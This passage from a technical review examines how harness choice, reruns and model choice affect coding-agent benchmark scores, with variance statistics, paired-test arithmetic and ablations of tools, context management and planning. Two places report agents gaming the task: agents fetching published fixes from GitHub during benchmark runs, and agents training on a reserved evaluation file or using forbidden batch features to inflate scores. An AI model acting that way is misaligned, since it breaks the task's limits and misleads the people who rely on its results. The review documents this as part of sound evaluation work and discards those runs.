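Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two simple harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 trials in total. The best of ten identical runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination, so anyone who ran the agent once could have reported a score anywhere between the worst and the best. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier, and it lowered the score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, by 11 points in one of the harnesses.

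The standard deviation between identical runs had a median of 1.5 points. By the sample-size rule for A/B tests (16σ²/δ², with runs in place of users), detecting a true difference of 2 points takes 16 × 1.5²/2² = 9 runs of each agent, and detecting 1 point takes 36. A difference of 10 points usually shows up with a single run of each. These figures come from models well behind today's best and from harnesses that never compact the history, so a product such as Claude Code may vary more or less.

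In the same data, one harness effect is much too large to be chance. At its recommended temperature, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in nano-agent, a minimal harness the team wrote, and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, which has more features. Part of the gap may come from the tool-call limits, which were 100 in R2E-Gym and 500 in nano-agent. The other two models scored 3.0 and 7.5 points higher in R2E-Gym than in nano-agent.

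An agent's total score can stay steady across runs even when the tasks it solves change. When Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, it scored between 17.3% and 18.7% each time, but it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. The scores stayed close because the tasks gained and lost between runs mostly cancelled out. Measuring the effect of chance therefore requires comparing individual task results as well as total scores.

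### Three harnesses, seven models and a rerun

Liu and Han compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of running the agent again. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and reran every model in at least one of them. They dropped eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a public web service and divided the rest into two sets. One has the 45 tasks that developers expected to take more than an hour. The other has the remaining 447, of which the graders could score 445. Liu and Han ran four of the seven models on this larger set.

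In early runs that allowed internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials, and nearly always edited a file afterwards. The Claude models did this in 4 of 445. Trials that fetched the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for trials that never used the network. This difference doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of seeing the fix, because the agents chose when to look, but it was enough reason for Liu and Han to discard every run with web access. They then blocked the connection itself instead of relying on the prompt.

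These are the numbers of hard tasks solved, out of 45 unless the table gives another total. Where a cell has several numbers, each is a separate run:

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
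| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 of 44 | 17, 18 | 19 of 43, 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Each of the three harnesses scores highest with at least one model. Averaged over the seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses is 1.5 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. A single run can mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a lead of 11 points, but each harness solved 24 tasks in the second.

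### What flips can and cannot show

The flip rate is the share of tasks that pass in one of two runs and fail in the other. On the hard tasks, changing the harness but keeping the model gave a median flip rate of 13%, the same as running the agent again with no changes. Changing the model but keeping the harness gave a median of 26%.

Liu and Han also checked whether each harness reliably solves its own set of tasks. With the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses solved a task in each of the two rounds of runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 cases and the successful harness changed in 7, about what chance would produce. When they compared models instead, the same model succeeded both times in 10 of 15 such cases. This suggests a lasting difference between models, but with so few cases it could also be chance.

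Equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they look, however. Suppose a task's chance of success is p in one harness and q in the other. On average, a swap then flips more tasks than the two harnesses' own reruns do, by only:

extra flip rate = average of (p − q)²

If a better harness raised every task's chance of success from 50% to 60%, the pass rate would rise by 10 points but the flip rate by only 1, which is too little to detect with 45 tasks. The flip rates make it unlikely that the harness fully determines the outcome of many tasks, since a harness that turned a tenth of the tasks from certain failures into certain successes would add 10 points to the flip rate. But they can't rule out a modest improvement spread over many tasks. Testing for that requires comparing the pass rates directly.

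### A paired test, worked through

The best way to compare two pass rates is task by task. With a flip rate of 13%, one run in each of two harnesses on the same 445 tasks gives different outcomes on about 58 tasks. The other 387 pass in both runs or fail in both, so they don't favor either harness.

If the harnesses are equally good, each of the 58 flips is like a coin toss that decides which harness gets the task. The difference between their totals then has a standard deviation of √58, or about 7.6 tasks. As a share of all the tasks, that is:

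√58 / 445 ≈ 1.7 points

Chance produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard deviations only 5% of the time, so a lead becomes statistically significant at about 3.4 points. A 37-to-21 split of the 58 tasks would just pass. But a harness that really is 3.4 points better will fall short of that line in about half of all experiments. To clear it four times in five, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger:

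(1.96 + 0.84) × 1.7 ≈ 5 points

This 80% chance of detecting a real difference is the test's statistical power. Liu and Han get almost the same answer, 5.2 points, from an exact calculation with a slightly higher flip rate.

Pairing helps because it removes the effect of tasks that are easy or hard in both runs. If an analyst treated the two runs as separate samples, with pass rates around 80%, the smallest difference detectable four times in five would be about 7.5 percentage points. Pairing requires only keeping the result of each task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that developers publish paired differences whenever they compare models.

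Running each harness K times also helps, because it shrinks the 1.7 points to 1.7/√K. Detecting a 2-point difference on these 445 tasks therefore takes about six runs of each harness. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), two versions of a model in training differed by only 1.7 standard errors on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging each version's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance.

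The test has little power on 45 tasks. A flip rate of 13% gives about six flips, and even if one harness won all six, a result that lopsided would occur by chance 3% of the time. Liu and Han calculate that the test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Their results on the hard tasks therefore can't show that two harnesses perform equally well with any one model.

### The result on 445 tasks

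The larger set can. These are the differences in pass rate, in points, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to +1.1) | +2.9 (−0.3 to +6.1) | +4.7 (+1.6 to +7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) | +7.9 (+4.8 to +10.9) | +9.2 (+6.1 to +12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 (0.0 to +3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to +1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
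| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 (+0.4 to +3.9) | +1.8 (+0.2 to +3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to +1.2) |

Eight of the twelve intervals rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code leads mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends the most fixed text with every call and mini-SWE-agent the least, so this small gap strongly supports the view that capable models need little software around them, at least for repairing bugs in Python libraries.

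The two Qwen models did slightly better in mini-SWE-agent, though, and the other two did slightly better in Claude Code. This pattern falls just short of statistical significance, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the 0.2-point average difference applies to any particular model. With Opus 5.5, the comparison covers the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed, and only 18 of those had different outcomes. Claude Code failed 19 tasks and mini-SWE-agent failed 27. That 2-point gap in pass rate would mean 30% fewer failures with Claude Code if it were real, but it isn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

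The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show why a rerun matters even with 445 tasks. In the first run, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, which was significant after correction. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. A team that had done only the second run could have published the 3.4-point gap as a harness effect.

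The same model gave similar results on other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Where the harness did matter

The clearest exception in the table is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trails the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points. Every harness limits the length of a single response, and this model sometimes reasons past the limit. Much of the deficit seems to arise because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when that happens. A cut-off response ended 34 of its trials, and 33 of those failed, mostly before the agent had changed any code. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 trials, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one trial to the limit.

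Excluding tasks on which either harness hit a limit or lost its trial to a technical fault roughly halves the two deficits, to 3.4 and 4.6 points. Direct tests of the explanation are less conclusive. When Liu and Han quadrupled OpenCode's limit on 73 affected tasks, its successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 trials, which could still be chance. They also copied Claude Code's prompt to continue into OpenCode and reran 41 tasks that had failed after hitting the limit. The success rate was 63% with the prompt and 59% without it. But being cut off is partly a matter of chance, and the model rarely overran the limit the second time, so the prompt was seldom needed.

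With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same harness did better in both runs. OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks each time, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. This lead of 14 percentage points has a 90% interval from 7 to 23, but it is the largest of 21 comparisons on the hard tasks, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. On the other 445 tasks, the lead was under 2 points. Across all 490 tasks it was about 3 points, which is a better guide for someone whose work resembles the whole benchmark.

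The two results show that whether OpenCode is a good harness depends on the model, so a company can't settle the question from either one. When trials fail, the company should check how they ended, and rule out a length limit before looking for subtler causes.

### One task, 52 times

A team that gives an agent a single important job cares less about averages over hundreds of tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) repeats one such job many times. The agent receives working code that trains a program to predict whether a flight will leave late, and tries to improve the predictions. The grader tests the delivered code on a million flights the agent never saw. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The original code scores 0.7148.

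The main study paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among runs that followed the rules, scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. The average scores of the six pairings spanned only 0.0095, from 0.7361 to 0.7456. In comparisons of two harnesses using the same model, with three runs each, the harness with the lower long-run average came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

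After 52 runs, each average is accurate to about 0.0015, so the gap between the best and worst pairing is real, but it is too small to see in a few runs. By the 16σ²/δ² rule, detecting the widest gap between two harnesses with the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

Variation between runs could also hide the effect of changing the model. In a follow-up with about 150 runs of each model, the larger GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.3 Flash by 0.0091 on average, far more than chance would explain. Yet comparing a single run of each would have favored the smaller model 28% of the time. The gain also depended on the harness, at 0.0152 in pi and 0.0055 in OpenCode, although the researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data.

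Ten of the 312 runs in the main study broke the task's rules, and they included the seven highest scores. Five trained on a labeled file that the rules reserved for evaluation. The other five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were supposed to predict one by one. Without the ten, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Four of the five runs that trained on the reserved file used Hermes with GLM-5.3 Flash, enough to change the ranking of the three harnesses with that model. Hermes comes first if all runs count and second if the rule-breaking runs are excluded.

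Running the agent again was much more useful for getting a good result than for ranking harnesses. Taking the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the rules, raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as upgrading the model did. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other tasks, or even to data from other years. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the original code remained.

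### Reconciling the large gaps with the small ones

Chance explains some of the published gaps between harnesses but not the largest. If five equally good harnesses each ran once and the flip rate was 13%, the best would typically beat the worst by about 5 points on 152 tasks and about 3 points on 350. Sun and colleagues found a 4.9-point spread for GPT-5.5 on 152 tasks, which is about what chance alone would produce. Chance alone would not produce gaps as large as the 27.4 points that Zheng and colleagues found on 350 tasks or the 23.8 points that Yao and colleagues found after averaging over eight models.

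Those two comparisons included general assistants such as OpenClaw, whose score moved by more than 50 points in Zheng and colleagues' test of adapters. Liu and Han chose three mature programming harnesses and fixed problems that would have unfairly handicapped one of them. OpenCode, for example, normally downloads a search program when it first needs one, which fails offline, so they installed it in advance. The large spreads measure how much harnesses of every kind can differ, while the small ones measure how much a programmer gains by switching between good coding agents.

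Evidence from other fields also falls between the extremes. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and divided the variation in scores among its sources. On average over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the fit between a particular model and harness for another 12%, and reruns for 18%. The harness mattered somewhat more than running the agent again if its fit with the model is included. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness on every kind of task, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues expected in their argument for disclosure.

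The harness mattered most when agents had to find facts in long patient histories, where it and its fit with the model accounted for 40% of the variation. Much of the effect came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the two kinds of task where this could be checked, the share of trials with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. OpenCode's cut-off responses fit the same pattern, in which a harness causes failures more by keeping the agent from finishing than by making the model worse at solving the task.

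Two further studies found opposite results. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests whether agents can organize scattered information. Average scores differed by at most 1.3 points between harnesses, 0.4 points between three identical runs of one agent, and 27.2 points between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses on a benchmark for general assistants and found large effects that depended on the model. In one analysis, one harness multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for the reference model but cut them by more than half for Haiku, a small Claude model.

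The findings of small differences also don't cover tight context windows, where Lewis found a large harness effect. Liu and Han gave their Qwen models windows of 131,000 tokens, more than six times as large as the smallest in Lewis's experiment. Lewis notes that nobody can tell at the start of a long task whether the window will fill up.

Even in ordinary bug repair, Liu and Han's design could miss useful differences between harnesses. One run on 445 tasks will often miss a gain of 2 or 3 points with a particular model, and a developer might reasonably want that gain if it costs nothing. Blocking the internet also removed any benefit from a harness's web tools, which programmers use in ordinary work. Because the tasks are public, models may already know some of the answers, which would leave less for any harness to improve.

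More reruns would not show whether the findings hold for other tasks. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each model always gives the same answers, the second will win every rerun by two questions, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Only new tasks, such as those in a company's own code, can reveal that kind of luck.

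## Which parts of a harness help, and for which models and tasks?

Liu and Han found an average difference of only 0.2 points between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, but a small average difference can hide larger effects that cancel out. A planning tool might help a weak model and do nothing for a strong one, or good tools might make up for poor context management. Comparing whole harnesses can't separate these effects, but an ablation can, because it changes only one part of the harness.

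### Two ablation studies

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a small harness for this purpose. They kept four parts fixed: the loop, which runs for at most 300 steps, permissions, stuck detection and an automatic check of edited Python files. They varied the other three parts: context management, planning and tools.

The study compared five ways of managing context, each with windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens, for 20 settings. Two more settings used the largest window and the fullest context management, but one had no planning and the other had no workspace tool except the shell. The team ran all 22 settings with four models on SWE-bench Verified and on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, for 176 combinations.

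Three of the models are Nvidia's Nemotron-3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they range from weak to strong. The fourth is Mistral Medium 3.5, from a different developer. The table shows how much each part changes the pass rate, in percentage points. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model and benchmark | Pass rate with all parts | Context management, 32,000 window | Context management, 128,000 window | Planning | File and search tools |
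|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B, SWE-bench | 25.2% | +11.8† | +0.4 | +11.6† | +15.0† |
| Nemotron 120B, SWE-bench | 44.0% | +30.8† | +3.8 | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Nemotron 550B, SWE-bench | 65.8% | +49.2† | +6.0† | −2.0 | −3.6† |
| Mistral, SWE-bench | 68.6% | +51.2† | +1.2 | −0.4 | +23.2† |
| Nemotron 30B, Terminal-Bench | 13.5% | +11.2† | +2.2 | +4.5 | +10.1† |
| Nemotron 120B, Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | +2.2 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +4.5 |
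| Nemotron 550B, Terminal-Bench | 44.9% | +4.5 | +10.1† | −1.1 | −5.6 |
| Mistral, Terminal-Bench | 37.1% | +21.3† | +2.2 | −2.2 | −6.7 |

Each setting had only one trial per task, and a single Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.1 points, so the small differences could easily be due to chance.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, worked in the opposite direction, adding parts to mini-SWE-agent to build what they call NanoHarness. They tested the parts on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which the agent gets a working program and must write a new one from scratch that behaves the same way. Each task's score is the share of tests that the new program passes. Both models in this test, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were among the strongest in their families.

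### Tools

The number of tools varies widely between harnesses. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding harnesses, counts one tool in mini-SWE-agent and 43 in Claude Code. Fan and colleagues' full set has eight: the shell, plus tools to read, write, edit, list, find and search files and to fetch web pages. The editing tool replaces an exact piece of text and works only on files the model has read in full.

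The weakest model, the 30B Nemotron, needed these tools. When it had only the shell, it kept calling tools that were not available, and 66% of its Terminal-Bench trials ended after such calls. Some of this loss may come from the harness, since another harness could return an error message and let the model try again.

The 550B Nemotron solved more tasks when it had only the shell. It also cost 53% less per task on SWE-bench Verified and 30% less on Terminal-Bench. It made fewer calls because it combined several operations into one command. Its largest edit to a file was typically 54 lines long instead of 18.

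The Mistral model's results show that strength alone doesn't determine how much a model benefits from tools beyond the shell. With all the tools, it scored slightly higher than the 550B Nemotron on SWE-bench Verified, but it lost 23.2 points when it had only the shell. Nearly a third of its shell-only trials ended before it had edited any file, compared with 1.2% when it had the full set. On Terminal-Bench, it did somewhat better with only the shell. Even with every tool available there, it used the shell for 72% of its actions, compared with 40% on SWE-bench Verified. A team could log the shell's share of its own model's actions as a simple first hint about whether the other tools are worth including in the preamble.

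Some of the file tools' benefit may come from the automatic check of edited code, which those tools trigger but edits made through the shell do not.

On ProgramBench, adding four file tools to mini-SWE-agent raised the score by 4.57 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models are capable, but rebuilding a program requires creating and revising many files, so file tools are more useful there than in a typical bug fix.

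### Context management, step by step

Fan and colleagues combined three ways to shorten a history. The harness can replace an old tool result with a stub, a short note giving the number of lines and characters removed. It can store the original and give the model a tool to recall it. It can also ask the model, in a separate call, to summarise older events under fixed headings such as the goal, the files touched, the errors met and the next step.

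Their staged method uses all three, with a soft limit at 60% of the usable window and a hard limit at 85%. It always keeps the preamble, the task description and the most recent turns whole, and can shrink only the part in between. The recent turns it protects can fill up to 30% of the window, but it always keeps at least two.

Suppose the usable window is 100,000 tokens, so the limits are 60,000 and 85,000. After some searching and reading, the history reaches 62,000 tokens. The middle part contains eight large tool results totaling 20,000 tokens. The harness stores the originals and replaces each with a 50-token stub, which reduces the history to 42,400 tokens.

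The agent keeps working, and the harness keeps replacing large results as they age. But the model's own messages and its edits also pile up, and stubs can't shorten those. Eventually the history reaches 90,000 tokens. Replacing one more result of 3,000 tokens brings it only to 87,050, which is still above the hard limit. The harness therefore has the model summarise the oldest 40,000 tokens of the middle part in 2,000:

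| Moment | Preamble and task | Middle | Recent turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History passes the soft limit | 5,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 62,000 |
| After eight stubs | 5,000 | 7,400 | 30,000 | 42,400 |
| Much later, history passes the hard limit | 5,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| After one more stub | 5,000 | 52,050 | 30,000 | 87,050 |
| After the summary | 5,000 | 14,050 | 30,000 | 49,050 |

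The team compared this method with stubs alone, stubs with recall, summaries alone, and no management at all. Without management, 78.7% of SWE-bench Verified trials ended because the history outgrew the window when the window was smallest, and 8.7% did when it was largest. No trial ended this way under the four managed versions. Their average lead over no management was 35.7 points in the smallest window, falling to 15.9, 5.5 and 2.7 as the window grew. On Terminal-Bench, the lead fell from 9.5 points to 2.8.

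On SWE-bench Verified, context management helped the stronger models most in the small context window, because they would have solved more of the trials that were otherwise cut off. It changed little about how the agents behaved at any given point in a trial, and mostly let them continue long enough to edit and test the code.

The four managed versions solved similar numbers of tasks, so cost is the main reason to choose between them. The staged method was the cheapest on average in every window. Making a stub needs no model call, and clearing space early means fewer summaries. However, the team's prices don't include a discount for cached text. Users who get that discount may save less, because each stub changes the middle of the prompt.

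Storing the originals brought no benefit. Stubs with recall beat plain stubs in 15 of 32 comparisons and lost in 14. In 36 of the 64 settings that offered recall, the model never used it.

### Why compression helped in one study and hurt in the other

When Hu and colleagues added context compression to mini-SWE-agent, its ProgramBench score fell by 4.86 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The compression saves large tool outputs to files and leaves only a file path and a short preview in the prompt. It trims older messages when the history gets long, and asks the model for a summary if the history still exceeds the token budget. They set this budget at 350,000 tokens, nearly three times the largest context window in Fan and colleagues' study.

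The budget was so large that few trials needed compression. Without compression, Qwen3.7-Max processed 3.98 million prompt tokens over 104 steps, or about 38,000 per step, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged about 71,000 per step. Some trials must have grown much longer, but a typical one stayed far below the budget. Compression could still remove useful details from these shorter trials. The previews are a likely cause, since they can hide information long before the history is full, but Hu and colleagues did not test the stages separately.

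The tasks also differ in how much old detail they need. A bug fix often depends on a few passages of code that the agent can read again. An agent rebuilding a program has to remember many small facts about how the original behaves, and most of the evidence for them is in old tool output. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the loss of requirements and debugging history.

Trial lengths support the same conclusion. In Fan and colleagues' tests with small context windows, context management made trials longer by preventing crashes. On ProgramBench, compression cut the number of steps by 41% with Qwen3.7-Max and 62% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, perhaps because the agents could no longer see how much they had left to do. This saved a lot of tokens but produced worse programs.

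Both studies therefore support compressing the history only when it might otherwise exceed the context window. Lewis's experiment fits this too, since shortening old results no longer helped with the largest window.

### Planning

In these harnesses, the model plans by keeping a to-do list. It writes the list with a special tool, marks one item as in progress and updates the list as it works. Fan and colleagues' harness shows the current list before every turn but does not keep old copies in the history.

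The list mainly kept the weakest model, the 30B Nemotron, from stopping early. Without the list, the model's median SWE-bench trial lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of trials ended with no edit to the code. With it, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. The pass rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%, and the cost per task rose from 2 to 9 cents.

With the strongest models, the list saved money instead. The 550B Nemotron's median trial fell from 108 turns to 74, mostly because the model did less checking after its edits. Its cost fell by about 30%, and Mistral's fell by 32%. Fan and colleagues call the lost checks redundant, and the pass rates mostly support this. All four changes in pass rate for these two models were slightly negative, but none was significant. Someone whose own tests are weaker than the benchmark's might still prefer to pay for the extra checking.

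Hu and colleagues also found small gains from a to-do list on ProgramBench, with both models.

### Subagents and stored skills

A subagent is a separate agent that the main agent starts to do one piece of the work. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a subagent as having its own context window and returning only its result. This keeps the main agent's history short, but the main agent never sees anything the subagent left out of its result.

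Hu and colleagues tested two sets of subagents, one general and one made for the task. The general set divided the work into requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair. It lowered the score with both models, and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro it also used 52% more prompt tokens. The task-specific set studied how the original program behaves, compared the new program's output with the original's, and reviewed the work before submission. It raised the score by 5.91 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 4.46 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, more than any other single part of the harness.

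Delegating work is therefore not useful in itself. The successful subagents reported where the main agent's program differed from the original, which is what the tests measure. Much ordinary programming has no finished program to compare against, so the same gain may be hard to get there.

A stored skill is a written procedure, such as how to diagnose a failed build, that the harness keeps in a file. The prompt contains only a short catalogue of skills, and the model loads the full text of each as needed. Hu and colleagues' six skills gave a moderate gain with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a smaller one with Qwen3.7-Max. The increase in prompt tokens was small, at 3% and 13% respectively.

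### Stuck detection

An agent can repeat a useless action until it reaches its step limit, by which point most of the budget is gone. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a more precise check, which compares each call's tool and exact arguments with those of earlier calls. If an agent keeps trying to read a missing file, the check catches it within three repetitions, but it still allows an agent to read ten different files in a row.

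Fan and colleagues' harness sends the model a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the trial after eight identical calls that fail. Even a slight change in the arguments resets the count, so an agent that keeps varying them can still loop without triggering either rule.

Loops are common enough to matter. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three small open models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 35% of the 1,100 failed trials, the agent stalled, went in circles or ran out of budget before finishing a repair. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, these made up 95% of the failures in SWE-agent and 32% in OpenHands. The model solved 22 tasks in SWE-agent and 63 in OpenHands, but the harnesses had different limits, so better loop detection may not explain the gap.

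*DeLoop* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from a compressed history, failed 48% of the trials in which it repeated actions and 12% of those in which it didn't. This difference doesn't show how many failures a loop detector would prevent, because a hard task can cause both the repetition and the failure.

There is little direct evidence that reminders work. In *RADAgent* (2026), which covers an agent for processing genetic data, a reminder stopped the loop in 12 of 14 cases. The paper also includes an ablation, but it uses a simulated model programmed to stop when reminded, so it tests the harness's code rather than how a real model responds. Fan and colleagues never switched their detector off, and Lewis tested a detector together with other changes, so neither study shows how much stuck detection adds to a coding agent's pass rate.

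### All the parts together

With every part switched on, NanoHarness scored 50.25 with Qwen3.7-Max, 7.37 points above plain mini-SWE-agent's 42.88. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored 51.35, 6.21 points above mini-SWE-agent's 45.14. OpenCode and Claude Code scored only 1.1 to 2.1 points higher than NanoHarness, so a few simple parts provided most of the commercial-grade harnesses' advantage over mini-SWE-agent.

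If their effects were independent, the file tools and the task-specific subagents would together add 10.5 points with Qwen3.7-Max, which is more than the full set added. The full set also included the compression and the general subagents, each of which lowered the score when added alone. Hu and colleagues did not report a version without those two parts, and it might well do better. They also did not report margins of error.

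One task was to rebuild jq, a program for processing structured data. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent ran the original program 133 times to study its behavior, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. In NanoHarness, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. When the task was to rebuild calcurse, a calendar program, the agent ran the original 3 times in mini-SWE-agent and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 45 times and 75% in NanoHarness. Hu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, but the cases show how a harness can help a capable model by directing its effort.

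### Bug repair and whole programs

The other half of Hu and colleagues' study compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on three benchmarks. On 300 bug-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode led by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, and by 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and led by only 0.6 points, or two tasks, with the strongest.

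Building whole programs gave the opposite result. On 70 ProgramBench tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench's 54 tasks, in which an agent uses an existing code repository to reach a practical goal, the benefit began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Weaker models apparently couldn't make good use of the extra tools and procedures on these tasks.

Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few files, so a strong model needs little help organising the work. Developers may also have trained their models heavily on bug repair. If training is the main reason, the harness's advantage on whole programs could also shrink once developers train models to write them.

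### Two checks on other work

*OS-BENCH* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving code between Windows and Linux. The new code had to work on the target system without breaking anything on the original one. Of the 91 tasks with Linux as the target, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 when it ran in SWE-agent, 15 in Claude Code and 21 in OpenHands.

Sonnet's scores varied more across harnesses than those of the other five models in the study, so its result is weaker evidence that the harness matters than it looks. For each of the other five, the best harness solved between 1 and 6 more tasks than the worst. Averaged over all six models, OpenHands solved 18.8 tasks, Claude Code 17.8 and SWE-agent 16.3, a spread of under 3 tasks. The Sonnet figures also pool two runs and count a task as solved if either run succeeded, so they aren't comparable with the other models' scores.

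The harness with the most parts did not win either. Claude Code, the only one of the three with subagents, came first with two models and tied for first with a third. The researchers' instructions allowed it just one tool call per reply, which may have held it back under a limit of 100 steps.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied longer stretches of work by turning the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. Each request starts a new conversation, but the agent works on the code it left after the previous request and isn't told whether that code was right. Ten models in mini-SWE-agent completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains.

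Cuadron and Gupta then ran four of the models in Codex, OpenHands and pi on 58 of the chains. Of the twelve comparisons with mini-SWE-agent, one was a tie and mini-SWE-agent did better in the other eleven, five of them by more than chance would easily explain. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 39 chains in mini-SWE-agent and between 31 and 35 in the others. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 in mini-SWE-agent and 15 in Codex. With one attempt per chain, the intervals still allow for gains of several points from the other harnesses in some pairings, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

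Information from outside did help. When the agent was told that its last request had failed a check and got one chance to repair it, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. More specific information helped more. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when told which tests had failed, and 16.8% when told only that something was wrong. The repairs also broke working code more often, and the feedback came from hidden tests that an ordinary user doesn't have.

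### Do better models make harnesses unnecessary?

The claim is largely right about parts that make up for a missing skill. The smallest Nemotron needed a to-do list to keep going and special tools to edit files, while the largest solved more tasks with only a shell. OpenCode's shrinking lead on bug repair fits this pattern. But a strong model can also lack a skill, as Mistral's 23-point loss without file tools shows.

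The claim is wrong about limits that a more skilled model still faces. A trial that outgrows its context window fails however good the model is, and in small windows the strongest models lost the most. A larger window would solve that problem without any help from the harness. But a model also can't react to a failed test if the result isn't in its input, and getting the result there requires some connection to the world outside the model.

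The evidence is least settled for building whole programs. On ProgramBench, the strongest Qwen and DeepSeek models scored 7 to 9 points higher in OpenCode and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, which contradicts the claim that stronger models need a harness less. But the result rests on two models and one benchmark, and Cuadron and Gupta found no such gain on their chains. The tasks also differ, since each request in a chain is a fresh and fairly short job, while rebuilding a program is a single long one. An ablation on ProgramBench like Fan and colleagues', with repeated runs and several model sizes, would show whether the need for a harness fades there too.

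Until then, a team that upgrades its model should retest the parts of its harness one at a time. The same set of file tools raised the smallest Nemotron's score on SWE-bench Verified by 15 points, but lowered the largest Nemotron's score by 3.6 points and more than doubled its cost.

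## How far do faulty tasks, graders and machines distort scores?

A faulty test distorts a comparison between two harnesses more when the fault affects them unequally. A broken task that no agent can pass lowers every score but barely changes the gap between them. A memory limit that stops only the agents running large programs can create a gap even when the agents are equally skilled.

### Machines

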